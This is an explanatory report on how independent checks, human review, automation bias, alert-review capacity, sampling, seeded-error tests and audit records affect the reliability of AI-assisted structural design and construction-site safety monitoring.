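The value of a second check depends on how often the checker misses errors *that the designer has already missed*. The share of errors that get past both people is the designer's miss rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on those errors. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a firm's designs contain 1,000 errors and the designers miss 10 percent of them, or 100.

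| Second check | Checker's misses among those 100 | Share of all errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| Same AI model as the designer | 60 | 6% |
| Unrelated to the design | 10 | 1% |

The check with the shared model is still worth having because it removes 40 of the 100 errors, but the team may rely on it as if it removed 90.

An ordinary test of the checker might not show the difference. Suppose the firm plants all 1,000 errors in a test, and the checker who shares the designer's model misses 60 of the 100 that the designers missed but only 40 of the other 900. Her overall miss rate is 10 percent, the same as the unrelated checker's. To find the weakness, the firm has to test her on errors that got past its own designers and tools, such as those found on site.

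The 1 percent is also a best case for two people working without AI, because some errors are hard for anyone to see.

### The Florida bridge review

On 15 March 2018, a concrete footbridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one bridge worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculating the load and capacity at a joint where two truss members met the deck.

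Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design and missed the errors. This was nominally an independent peer review, but NTSB records that FIGG hired the reviewer. ENR reports that the fee fell from $110,000 to $61,000 and that the review did not cover the truss joints or the stages of construction. FIGG said the scope had not changed. The NTSB's vice chairman criticised Louis Berger for lowering its bid to get the work and reducing the scope of the review, according to ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse*.

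The bridge failed at a joint before construction was complete, and the review had not covered that joint or that stage of construction. Even a checker from a completely separate firm will miss any errors in the parts she doesn't examine.

Louis Berger was not properly qualified for the job either. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) had listed the firm on its website as prequalified to evaluate that type of bridge, but told investigators that the listing was a "technical error" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The NTSB found that FDOT should have verified the firm's qualifications (Construction Business Owner, 2019).

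FIGG had another chance to bring in a checker when the joint cracked, but its engineer of record did not recognise how serious the cracks were and did not get an independent review of the plan to deal with them. A crew was retensioning steel rods in one of the truss members when the bridge fell. The NTSB also faulted five organisations, including FIGG, the university and FDOT, for failing to stop work and close the road.

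The bridge would have been Category 3 under the British rules because it had a span of about 53 metres and post-tensioned members. The authority would have had to agree that the checker had relevant experience, and the check would have had to cover the joints. Florida has since tightened its process. By 2024, FDOT required a pre-approved firm to design pedestrian bridges and required certificates of independent peer review when the design was 90 and 100 percent complete.

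A certificate is more useful if it lists what the reviewer did not check. This matters even more with AI, since a tool that can't read one of the drawings may still produce a report that lists no errors.

### Checking an AI's design with a solver

Conventional software can check some of an LLM's work. A *solver* calculates the forces and deflections in a structural model, and a *code checker* compares them with the limits in a building code. In a solver loop, the LLM proposes member sizes, the solver analyses them and the code checker lists any violations. The LLM then revises the sizes, and the cycle repeats until no violations remain or the system reaches a set limit.

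Checking an LLM's design with a structural solver is more independent than asking the LLM to review its own answer, because the solver applies the laws of mechanics and the LLM's arguments for a weak beam don't affect the result.

In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (August 2026), Luo, Lin and colleagues measured how much such a loop helps. They tested 44 cases, mainly with the model DeepSeek V4, and compared a single prompt, one agent with tools, five agents without a repair loop, and the same five agents with one. They ran each five-agent version ten times per case.

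| Structure | Cases | Compliant without the loop | Compliant with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The single prompt and the single agent also reached 56.8 percent, so adding agents did not help by itself. The gain came from specific feedback, such as telling the LLM that deflection is 21 percent over the limit and that the section needs to be deeper. The system allows up to ten rounds of repairs. When Luo and colleagues removed this repair step on a subset of nine cases, compliance fell from 100 to 71 percent. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, though they tried this on only five cases.

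About six of the 440 runs with the loop still failed, all of them frames. The loop can resize members but can't change the layout, and some layouts needed changing. The system marked those designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer, which is much safer than passing them.

The study also found that repeated one-shot attempts at the model's most predictable setting received exactly the same score. A second check by the same model at that setting would therefore have added almost nothing.

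In these results, "compliance" means only that simple, flat structures passed code checks, mainly for deflection, stress and slenderness. Luo and colleagues used the same code checker to guide the repairs and to decide whether the final design complied, so an error in it could affect both. They tested the solver more independently, comparing its results on ten standard cases with textbook formulas or a separate program, and the differences stayed within 3 percent. They have left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. Their tables are also inconsistent about which cases started with undersized members, so the breakdown of where the improvement came from is less reliable than the overall rates.

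A solver also takes its loads as given, so the loop would pass a transfer beam sized without the load from the rooftop plant. More rounds would not catch the error, because the system keeps the span and load fixed while it adjusts the sizes. Before the analysis, the system shows the user a preview of the supports and loads and waits for confirmation. In the experiments, however, a script gave the default responses, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have noticed a missing load.

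The loop can even make a missing load more dangerous. In the study, it reduced material by about 6 percent and the average minimum safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7, which still left those beams and frames with plenty of spare strength. But a transfer beam trimmed until it only just passed at 900 kN would be about 17 percent over the limit at 1,050 kN, whereas an oversized beam might have carried the extra load.

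Compliance also doesn't show that the brief was right. If the brief describes a clothes shop but the client plans to store pallets of floor tiles there, the slab can satisfy every clause of the code and still be designed for the wrong use. The model's supports may not match the drawings, or the code-checking software may use an old edition of the code. The independent checker has to compare the brief with the client's plans, the model with the drawings, and the software's edition of the code with the current one. She can spend most of her time on these comparisons if the software has already done the arithmetic.

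### When the building department also uses AI

A building department doesn't work for the designer, but the software it uses may still affect how independent its review is. The city and county of Los Angeles, for example, have adopted an AI plan checker from Archistar to speed up rebuilding after the 2025 wildfires. The Mayor's Office launched the city's version as a voluntary pilot that let applicants find problems before submitting their plans.

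LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a joint presentation by the county, the city and Archistar, describes how applicants upload their drawings, receive a clause-by-clause report and include it with their application. The tool checks zoning limits and features such as room sizes, ceiling heights, windows and smoke alarms. It does not cover structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Staff still review applications. A later LA County presentation describes the public works department's use of the tool as a pilot for fire rebuilds only.

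A clean report from this tool would therefore be no evidence about a transfer slab. For room sizes, the tool probably helps, because applicants can correct simple mistakes early and staff can spend their time on harder questions. But the report isn't a second check, because the applicant and the department are both reading output from the same tool. Once an applicant has corrected everything it flagged, running it again on the corrected drawings should find little or nothing new. In the earlier example, close to 10 percent of the errors would remain instead of 1 percent.

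The independent check is the staff member who reads the drawings. She provides much less protection if a clean report leads her to skip them. Skipping them for that reason is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without verifying it.

In its part of the presentation, Archistar goes further than the pilot, claiming that the tool can cut technical reviews from three or more to one and that some cities let the software give full approval with no technical review. This could be reasonable for ceiling heights, where a mistake is seldom dangerous and anyone can check with a tape measure. It would be a bad idea for structural calculations, especially if designers had already used the same tool to get their designs to pass. The county hopes to use AI for more thorough checks, but the presentation does not propose removing human review.

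A department that extended AI screening to structures could use a different model from the one it offers applicants. It could also have an engineer review a random sample of the applications in which the AI found no problems, without seeing the AI report. If the engineer found serious errors in 6 of 200, the department would have a rough estimate of what its tool misses and real errors on which to test the next version.

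## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A checker with her own methods and software can still accept a wrong figure because an AI system produced it. Her independence helps her catch the error only if she looks for it. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments, many with doctors, on how people treat answers that a machine has already given them.

### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it, leads to two kinds of error, according to the review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when an engineer signs an AI draft that wrongly puts a 900 kN load on the transfer beam. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the software did not flag, as when a supervisor skips the ninth floor because the software shows no warnings.

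A missed error does not by itself prove automation bias. Suppose an engineer approves an AI-drafted calculation that leaves out the rooftop plant. There are at least four possible reasons, and they need different remedies:

| Why she missed it | How to tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know how to trace loads down to a column | She misses the same omission in a graduate's draft | Training, or a different reviewer |
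| She had four minutes | She finds it when she has an hour | More time or fewer items |
| The tool had a good record, so her firm checked only one beam in ten | The firm has test results that support the decision | A stricter rule for beams that could kill someone |
| Automation bias | She finds it in a graduate's draft in the same four minutes | A change in how and when she sees the AI's answer |

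These causes can overlap, since a rushed engineer may also be more willing to defer. The third is the hardest to separate from automation bias, because trusting a reliable tool is often sensible. Under the definition adopted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An engineer who rejects good calculations fails that standard, as does one who accepts everything, even from a tool that is usually right.

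### Experiments with doctors

In the most relevant experiments, researchers plant errors in AI advice and count how many professionals follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

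The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

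*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) isolates automation bias better. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. Lack of skill can't explain those 38 errors, because the experts had first answered correctly. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more common.

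That 7 percent understates how often wrong advice persuades people, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists in which wrong advice had a much greater effect. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

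*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. Reviewers lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 percent of observations, and accuracy improved overall. This is weaker evidence that the reviewers were vigilant, because even someone who always agreed with the AI would rarely be misled if it was rarely wrong.

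*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Experts doing tasks close to their real jobs showed much weaker effects or none.

None of these experiments tested structural engineers or site staff, and no published trial seems to have done so. The nearest evidence is a small study of an AI tool for designing gear trains, *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025). One experienced gear designer in the study simply took the AI's top suggestion. Once, when the tool rated every option equally likely, he became frustrated and indecisive instead of relying on his own intuition. This is an anecdote about one person, though many engineers will probably recognise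 the behaviour.

A construction risk assessment should therefore not use the medical figures as error rates. An engineer can often test a suspicious number with a short calculation, which a radiologist can't do with a mammogram. But forty pages of calculations take far longer to check than one image, and people defer to AI more when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort.

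Experience on the job may not teach reviewers to catch AI errors either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would respond weakly. The doctors then treated the patients and saw both groups respond equally, yet they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. A supervisor who sees a camera system misjudge the same scaffold every week may likewise be slow to stop trusting the system.

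### Do oversight rules control the software?

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. As Samsami summarises the argument, such rules place responsibility on people who lack the information, time or standing to exercise it, and so make the system legitimate without controlling it. Applied to a design office, it might run like this:

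1. A firm would not let its software size a transfer beam unsupervised, because the software is not reliable enough.
2. The firm adds a human reviewer, and the client and regulator accept the arrangement.
3. The reviewer has too little time, information or authority to catch most of the errors.
4. The firm therefore uses unreliable software on work that it would otherwise have kept the software away from, and if the beam cracks, the reviewer gets the blame.

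If all four steps hold, the review requirement has made the building less safe. This is a serious objection to much of what firms write in their AI policies. For instance, an article on the legal site Mondaq recommends contract clauses saying that AI output only supplements human judgment. A project could include such a clause and still give reviewers 40 seconds per item. AHRQ, a US health research agency, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

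The third step is the one open to dispute, because it depends on how the review is arranged. The doctors in the Pakistani trial still scored 73 percent when half of the AI recommendations they received were corrupted, so they did not simply copy the AI. There is some evidence that human oversight works when reviewers have enough time, information and authority.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the best recent evidence on whether extra information helps reviewers. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average from three different LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others,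 with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light could also be green for an error that all three models share.

In the experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a simple warning that the AI can be wrong also reduced how much people adopted its bias, though the participants were not experts.

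Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For a transfer beam, a paragraph about why 900 kN is reasonable would probably do more harm than good. A list of every load on the column, with the drawing each one came from, would let the engineer notice in a minute or two that the roof load is missing.

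Another measure is to make reviewers record their own estimate before they see the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. An engineer could write down the column load and a rough bending moment from the drawings before she opens the draft. If she has 1,050 kN and the draft has 900, she must explain the difference, and she is less likely to overlook it because she wrote down her own figure. This doesn't fully protect against over-reliance, since the pathologists also estimated first and still abandoned 38 correct answers. A firm should therefore also record any change from the first estimate and the reason for it. Estimating first also doesn't help if the engineer forgets the rooftop plant too, because the two figures will agree and she will feel more confident than she should.

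The evidence on time is mixed. Time pressure did not change how often those pathologists deferred to the AI, but a reviewer still cannot check forty pages in four minutes. There is even less evidence on reviewers' authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with accountability, but that finding does not show whether reviewers can refuse to sign. Review seems unlikely to work in a firm where a project manager can overrule an engineer's rejection without an engineering reason.

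Some doctors now worry instead that the human reviewer makes the results worse. A 2026 essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

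AI alone could become consistently better than AI with human review at narrow construction tasks, such as counting reinforcing bars. It would then make sense for reviewers to stop recounting and spend their time checking for information the software wasn't given, such as a change to the roof. Nobody has shown that AI alone is consistently better at whole structural designs.

A firm that relies on a reviewer to make its software safe should be able to show that the reviewer catches errors. Green's argument supports this requirement, but it doesn't show that human review is useless.

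### How many alerts can one person review?

Samsami argues that a firm must state its review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output its reviewers must cover. An auditor can test a procedure like "one supervisor reviews up to 60 alerts a day at two minutes each", but not one with only the instruction "a competent person reviews all alerts".

This example uses illustrative rates, not those of any product. Cameras on a site make 10,000 observations in a day, and 1 percent show something unsafe. The system detects 90 percent of the unsafe scenes and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the safe ones.

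| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Even with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, more than two thirds of the alerts are false because safe scenes are so much more common than hazardous ones. Reviewing all 288 alerts at two minutes each takes 9.6 hours, longer than most shifts. A supervisor with two hours can review 60 of them properly. If she picks those at random, she will reach about 19 of the 90 real hazards. Alternatively, she can glance at every alert for 25 seconds.

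The share of alerts that are false rises as a site gets safer. If only 0.1 percent of the observations were unsafe, the system would raise about 209 alerts, of which only 9 would be real. Supervisors on the safest sites would therefore have the most reason to stop paying attention to the alerts.

Ten hazards produce no alert, so even a perfect reviewer of alerts would miss them. She can influence how they are handled only if someone consulted her earlier about how the system should work. A named person should therefore approve the detection threshold, coverage and stop rules as well as the individual alerts.

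The *threshold* is the level of confidence at which the system raises an alert. Suppose raising it cuts the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 percent but also cuts detection from 90 to 80 percent. The supervisor would then have about 130 alerts, or 4.3 hours of work, but the system would miss 20 hazards instead of 10. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found a similar trade-off, since selective prediction also increased false negatives (missed problems). If nobody on site chooses the threshold, the supplier's default setting determines how many hazards the system misses.

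Grouping repeated observations of the same hazard into one alert would shorten the queue with fewer drawbacks than raising the threshold. One missing guardrail may produce forty observations in a morning, and combining them would save the supervisor more than an hour.

*Coverage* means the places, hours and hazards that the cameras can see. Approving it includes deciding who will walk the areas they can't see, though walks also help in the areas they can. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI look for hazards in parallel, a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it. If the cameras miss 10 hazards and a supervisor on foot would find 80 percent of those, only 2 would remain. This assumes that the supervisor and the cameras miss different things. In practice, a dark stairwell is hard for both, so the real figure would be higher.

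*Stop rules* define when the arrangement no longer works and what happens next. For example, if more than 60 alerts are waiting at the end of a shift, or a camera has been offline for an hour, the site goes back to full safety walks.

### Site hazard detection in the field

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few long trials of such a system at work, although in an underground mine rather than on a building site. For four months, the vision-language model monitored ten camera feeds while two inspectors watched the same feeds in shifts covering 18 hours a day. A person had to confirm every violation before it was recorded.

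| Who found the violation | Number |
|---|---|
| The system only | 64 |
| Both | 25 |
| The inspectors only | 7 |
| Total | 96 |

The system found 89 violations and the inspectors found 32. If violations were spread evenly over the day, the system's extra six hours a day account for only a small part of the difference. People watching ten screens for a whole shift will miss things, and these results are good evidence that a camera system can help them. But the inspectors also found seven violations that the system missed, and replacing them would have left those seven undetected.

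The number of violations missed by both the system and the inspectors can only be roughly estimated. The system found 25 of the 32 violations the inspectors found, or 78 percent. If it found 78 percent of all violations, there were about 114 in total, and about 18 were missed by both. The true number missed is probably higher, because a violation in poor light or behind a vehicle is hard for both to see.

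The false alarms are harder to judge. Before Wu and colleagues adapted the model further to the site, it wrongly flagged 75 of the 130 safe scenes in its test clips. At that rate, the illustrative building site would get about 5,700 false alarms a day instead of 198. In the same test, 88 percent of the violations the model reported were correct (its precision), but only because 85 percent of the clips showed violations. Wu and colleagues report just seven incorrect identifications during the four months. The adaptation may have greatly reduced false alarms, or the count may leave out alerts that reviewers dismissed. A buyer should ask how many alerts people had to review in total.

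Tests on construction images show a similar weakness. Zhou gave the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 140 real photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. It flagged 65 of the 70 in which an expert saw a violation, but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe ones. He points out that if a benchmark's safe photographs lack a worker or a machine, a model can score well just by detecting whether both are present. A contractor testing a product should therefore include plenty of photographs of people working safely near machinery.

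*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier research often found false alarms more damaging than misses to people's performance and trust in automation, although one study with easy-to-see errors found that both affected trust similarly. Results also don't transfer well between sites. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) lists differences between sites and the cost of retraining among the main barriers to detectors built for one task. A contractor should reapprove the threshold and coverage for each site and whenever a site changes a lot, such as when the scaffold comes down.

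### Letting a machine stop work

When a worker steps behind a reversing excavator, nobody has time to review an alert, so some systems can stop the machine automatically. It seems reasonable to let software stop work without approval but let only a person restart it, because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a wrong restart could kill someone.

The stop has to be safe, however. Freezing an excavator is usually fine, but freezing a crane with a precast panel swinging over a street is not, and halting a concrete pour halfway can leave a weak joint in a slab. Whoever approves a stop rule should define "stopped" for each machine. A crane, for example, might finish lowering its load into an empty zone and then accept no new lift.

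Frequent false stops would also undermine the rule, because someone would soon cover the sensor. If each of the 198 false alarms in the camera example stopped a crew for five minutes, the site would lose 16.5 crew-hours a day. Sites should therefore limit automatic stops to a few hazards that develop too fast for review and that the system detects reliably on that site. The system can report a missing guardrail to a supervisor, who can close the floor.

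Whoever restarts a machine should first check it in person or speak to someone who has. If supervisors had a restart button next to the alert on their phones, they would soon press it by reflex, and automation bias would return. The Mondaq article recommends that contracts require written procedures for overriding AI-controlled equipment. These procedures could specify who may restart each machine and what they must inspect first.

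### Random samples and what they miss

Pullinger and Rowlands say that under RICS rules, a written decision on the reliability of each output is generally neither necessary nor proportionate when AI automates outputs or produces a high volume of them. RICS members and firms must instead check randomised "dip samples" at regular intervals. They remain accountable for every output, including those they did not check.

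The standard gives no sample size and no interval. Thirty might seem a respectable number, but if 2 percent of the outputs are wrong, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.98 to the power of 30, or 55 percent. The sample would therefore include at least one error only 45 percent of the time. The table gives the figures for random samples from a large batch:

| Outputs that are wrong | Chance that 30 samples include an error | Samples for a 95% chance |
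|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

A sample of 30 will usually reveal that a tool has broken down, but it will often miss occasional errors. That may be enough for software that sorts photographs of defects by trade, since a plumbing photograph in the electrical folder does little harm, but it would not be enough for software that checks bolt grades.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in her sample. If automation bias or fatigue lowers her recognition rate to 70 percent, a sample of 30 items reveals a problem about a third of the time, and she needs to sample 213 items for a 95 percent chance of finding one. She could improve her odds by checking the source for each sampled item before looking at the AI's answer.

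Errors also come in clusters. If a tool misreads only the drawings from one fabricator, and those are 2 percent of the total, a random sample may include none of them. Checking a few drawings from every fabricator would reveal the problem much sooner than checking a larger random sample.

Dip samples can reveal the hazards that a camera system missed only if the firm draws them from the scenes without an alert. There are 9,712 of these scenes, and 10 contain hazards. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one, a reviewer would need to look at about 2,500 scenes. At two minutes each, this would take more than 80 hours, which is longer than walking the site.

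### Measuring whether an approval point works

The most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch errors is *seeded-error detection*, which means planting known errors in the material they review and counting how many they find. A firm might put 20 errors into AI-drafted submittal comments over three months, including a wrong bar size, an omitted load and a clause from a superseded code. If the reviewers find 15, their detection rate is 75 percent, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. Pooling results over a few years or from several offices would narrow that range.

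The seeded errors must never reach the site, so the firm should plant them in copies, or behind a hold point that stays closed until someone has removed every error and checked the removals against a list.

A good score on planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones if the planted errors are easier to find. People tend to plant wrong numbers because they are easy to create, but missing loads are harder to spot. Reviewers may also become more alert once they suspect a test, and people generally find common errors more readily than rare ones. It helps to plant errors that earlier reviewers missed, and to do so rarely.

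The *rejection rate* is easier to collect because the document system already has it, but it is also much easier to misread. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. A manager could mistake that figure for a sign of good reviewing, although 20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points were rejections of correct advice. Participants rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the incorrect advice, so they did only slightly better than someone rejecting items at random.

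The same experiment compared several ways of presenting the advice. With one, participants followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4 percent of the incorrect advice. The second presentation made them more trusting but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. A firm therefore needs to measure separately how often its reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, which it can do only with items whose correct answer it knows.

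*Time per item* is most informative when it is very short. An engineer who approved forty pages of calculations 50 seconds after opening them did not check them. But an experienced engineer who first wrote down her own estimate may need only a short time to see that a simple beam is fine. Long times show much less, because the file may have been open during lunch. If a manager sets a minimum of ten minutes, reviewers will learn to leave files open that long.

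To test the camera system, a supervisor could put a dummy in a high-visibility jacket inside an excavator's marked swing zone, with the machine isolated and its keys removed. If no alert appears, the problem is the threshold or the coverage. If an alert appears but nobody responds within the site's time limit, the problem is the review.

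## What the audit trail must contain

To show that someone checked a particular beam, a contractor needs records made while the work was under way. Tests with planted errors may show that its reviewers find three mistakes out of four, but not whether anyone checked that beam. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* distinguishes three meanings of "control": the rule on paper, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism ran. A policy that engineers must review all AI output is only a rule, and doesn't show that any review took place.

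### Four kinds of record

People often call all of these records "logs", but they answer different questions:

| Record | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool register | Which AI systems does the firm use, and for what? | The firm approved this tool in June for drafting beam calculations |
| System log | What did the software do, and when? | It opened the load schedule at 10:42 and ran the analysis program once |
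| Decision record | What did the AI contribute, who checked it, and what did they decide? | A checker found the load too low, and an engineer approved a corrected calculation |
| Audit trail | How did this result come about? | All of the above for one beam, linked and in time order |

None of the first three is enough alone. A log entry showing that an engineer clicked "accept" at 10:51 does not show whether she compared the load with the drawings. If she wrote in the decision record that she did, that is hard to check unless someone kept the load schedule.

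The audit trail consists mostly of links between the other records. Mondaq's *AI: It's Infrastructure* gives an example of a complete chain, from a board's approval of a use to the model version, its prompt and tool configuration, an event while the system was running, and finally whoever accepted the remaining risk. The technical logs can stay in another system as long as someone can connect them to the approvals. On a building project, the simplest way to do this is to give each decision a number and put that number on every related file and log entry.

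### A record for a 9-metre beam

Suppose a simply supported transfer beam spans 9 metres and carries a uniform load along its whole length. The correct design load, including the beam's own weight and the safety factors, is 80 kN per metre. The largest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, which gives 80 × 9² / 8 = 810 kNm. An AI tool drafts the calculation with a load of 60 kN per metre and gets 607.5 kNm, a quarter too low.

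The complete decision record might look like this. The people and the software are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and grade | Strength of transfer beam TB-07; approval plus independent check |
| AI contribution | Drafted the whole calculation |
| Model version and date | BeamDraft, model bd-2026-08-14, used on 14 September 2026 at 10:42 |
| Settings | Temperature 0; code search and analysis program switched on |
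| System instructions | Office template 12 |
| Prompt | Design TB-07 as a simply supported beam spanning 9 m, using the attached load schedule |
| Files and code edition supplied | Load schedule revision B; structural plans revision C; Eurocode 2 (EN 1992-1-1:2004) with the UK National Annex |
| Retrieved passages | Clauses 6.1, 6.2 and 9.2.1 |
| Tool calls and solver version | One run of the analysis program, version 8.2, with 60 kN/m over 9 m |
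| Raw output | Moment 607.5 kNm; shear 270 kN; beam 600 mm wide and 900 mm deep with four 25 mm bottom bars; all code checks passed |
| Tests | The checker added up the loads from the revision C plans before opening the draft, and got 80 kN/m and 810 kNm |
| Human edits | Load changed to 80 kN/m; five bottom bars instead of four; links redesigned for a shear of 360 kN |
| Evidence shown to the approver | Both calculations, both revisions of the load schedule, the plans and a list of the differences |
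| Decision | AI draft rejected; calculation revision 2 approved for detailing |
| Reasons | Revision B of the schedule predates the plant room above the beam and omits 20 kN/m; the revised beam can resist about 830 kNm |
| Names and times | Author J. Marsh; checker H. Novak, draft rejected 15 September, 11:05, and revision 2 agreed 16 September, 14:10; approver D. Pereira, 16 September, 15:30 |

The checker caught the error by independently adding up the loads from the current plans. The analysis program could not have caught it, because 607.5 kNm is the correct moment for a load of 60 kN per metre. The code checks passed because they relied on the same load. Four bars can resist about 675 kNm, which is enough for the draft's moment but a sixth less than the beam needs.

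### What each field is for

The fields on inputs help an investigator find the cause of an error. In this case, the author attached an old load schedule, and the tool did not detect that its revision letter differed from that of the plans. If the record had listed revision C of the schedule, a load of 60 in the tool call would have meant that the AI had misread the table. The *system instructions*, which the software adds before the user's prompt, can also cause this kind of error, for example by telling the model to assume a light roof load when nobody has specified one. The remedies for these three causes are, respectively, better control of files, a different tool, and a corrected template.

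Knowing the cause also helps the firm find other beams with the same problem. If the calculations for eleven other beams used the same load schedule, the firm can find them by searching for that file, provided the record names the file instead of only noting "load corrected".

The *temperature* setting controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, so a reader needs it to judge whether another run might have produced a different answer. The retrieved passages show which clauses the search gave the model. If an answer relies on any other clause, the model probably drew it from its training, and someone should look it up. The edition of the code matters even when the clause number is right, because clauses can change between editions.

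Recording the solver version has a similar purpose. If a supplier later announces a fault in the deflection check of version 8.2, the firm can list every calculation that used that version.

The audit trail must record the AI's raw output separately from the human edits. Otherwise, once an engineer has edited the draft, nobody can tell which figures came from the tool and which from the engineer, and the firm can't learn how often the tool is wrong. People are most likely to delete rejected drafts, but these are the best source of realistic errors for testing reviewers later.

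The record of a test should state what the checker compared, which source she compared it with, and what she found, not just "checked". Her entry is more valuable because she wrote down 80 before she saw the AI's 60. The system's clock should supply the times, because someone filling in the form a week later could easily put them in the wrong order.

Listing the evidence shown to the approver protects both her and the public. The record should make it obvious whether she saw both calculations and a list of differences, which would have given her a fair chance to judge them, or only a one-page summary. Later designers can also learn from the recorded reasons what the approval relied on, so they can see that another plant room would void it.

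Finally, the record should name a person, because "structures team" can't answer questions in a year's time.

### Software that keeps its own evidence

An engineer would not want to type all sixteen entries, and software can fill in most of them. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, describe a workbench for structural engineering agents that saves its evidence at every stage. The chain has five links:

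1. The system records the user's request, the project files and the kind of structure it takes them to describe.
2. It saves a structural model with its geometry, supports, materials and loads.
3. It checks the model for problems such as missing supports and saves the results.
4. It records which analysis program ran, what the program returned and any errors.
5. It writes a report linked to those saved results.

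Each later step has to use the saved model, so the agent may not rebuild the load from what someone said earlier in the chat. Each item has a revision number and lists the names of the items it depends on. If an engineer changes the load on the beam, the system creates a new revision and keeps the old one unchanged.

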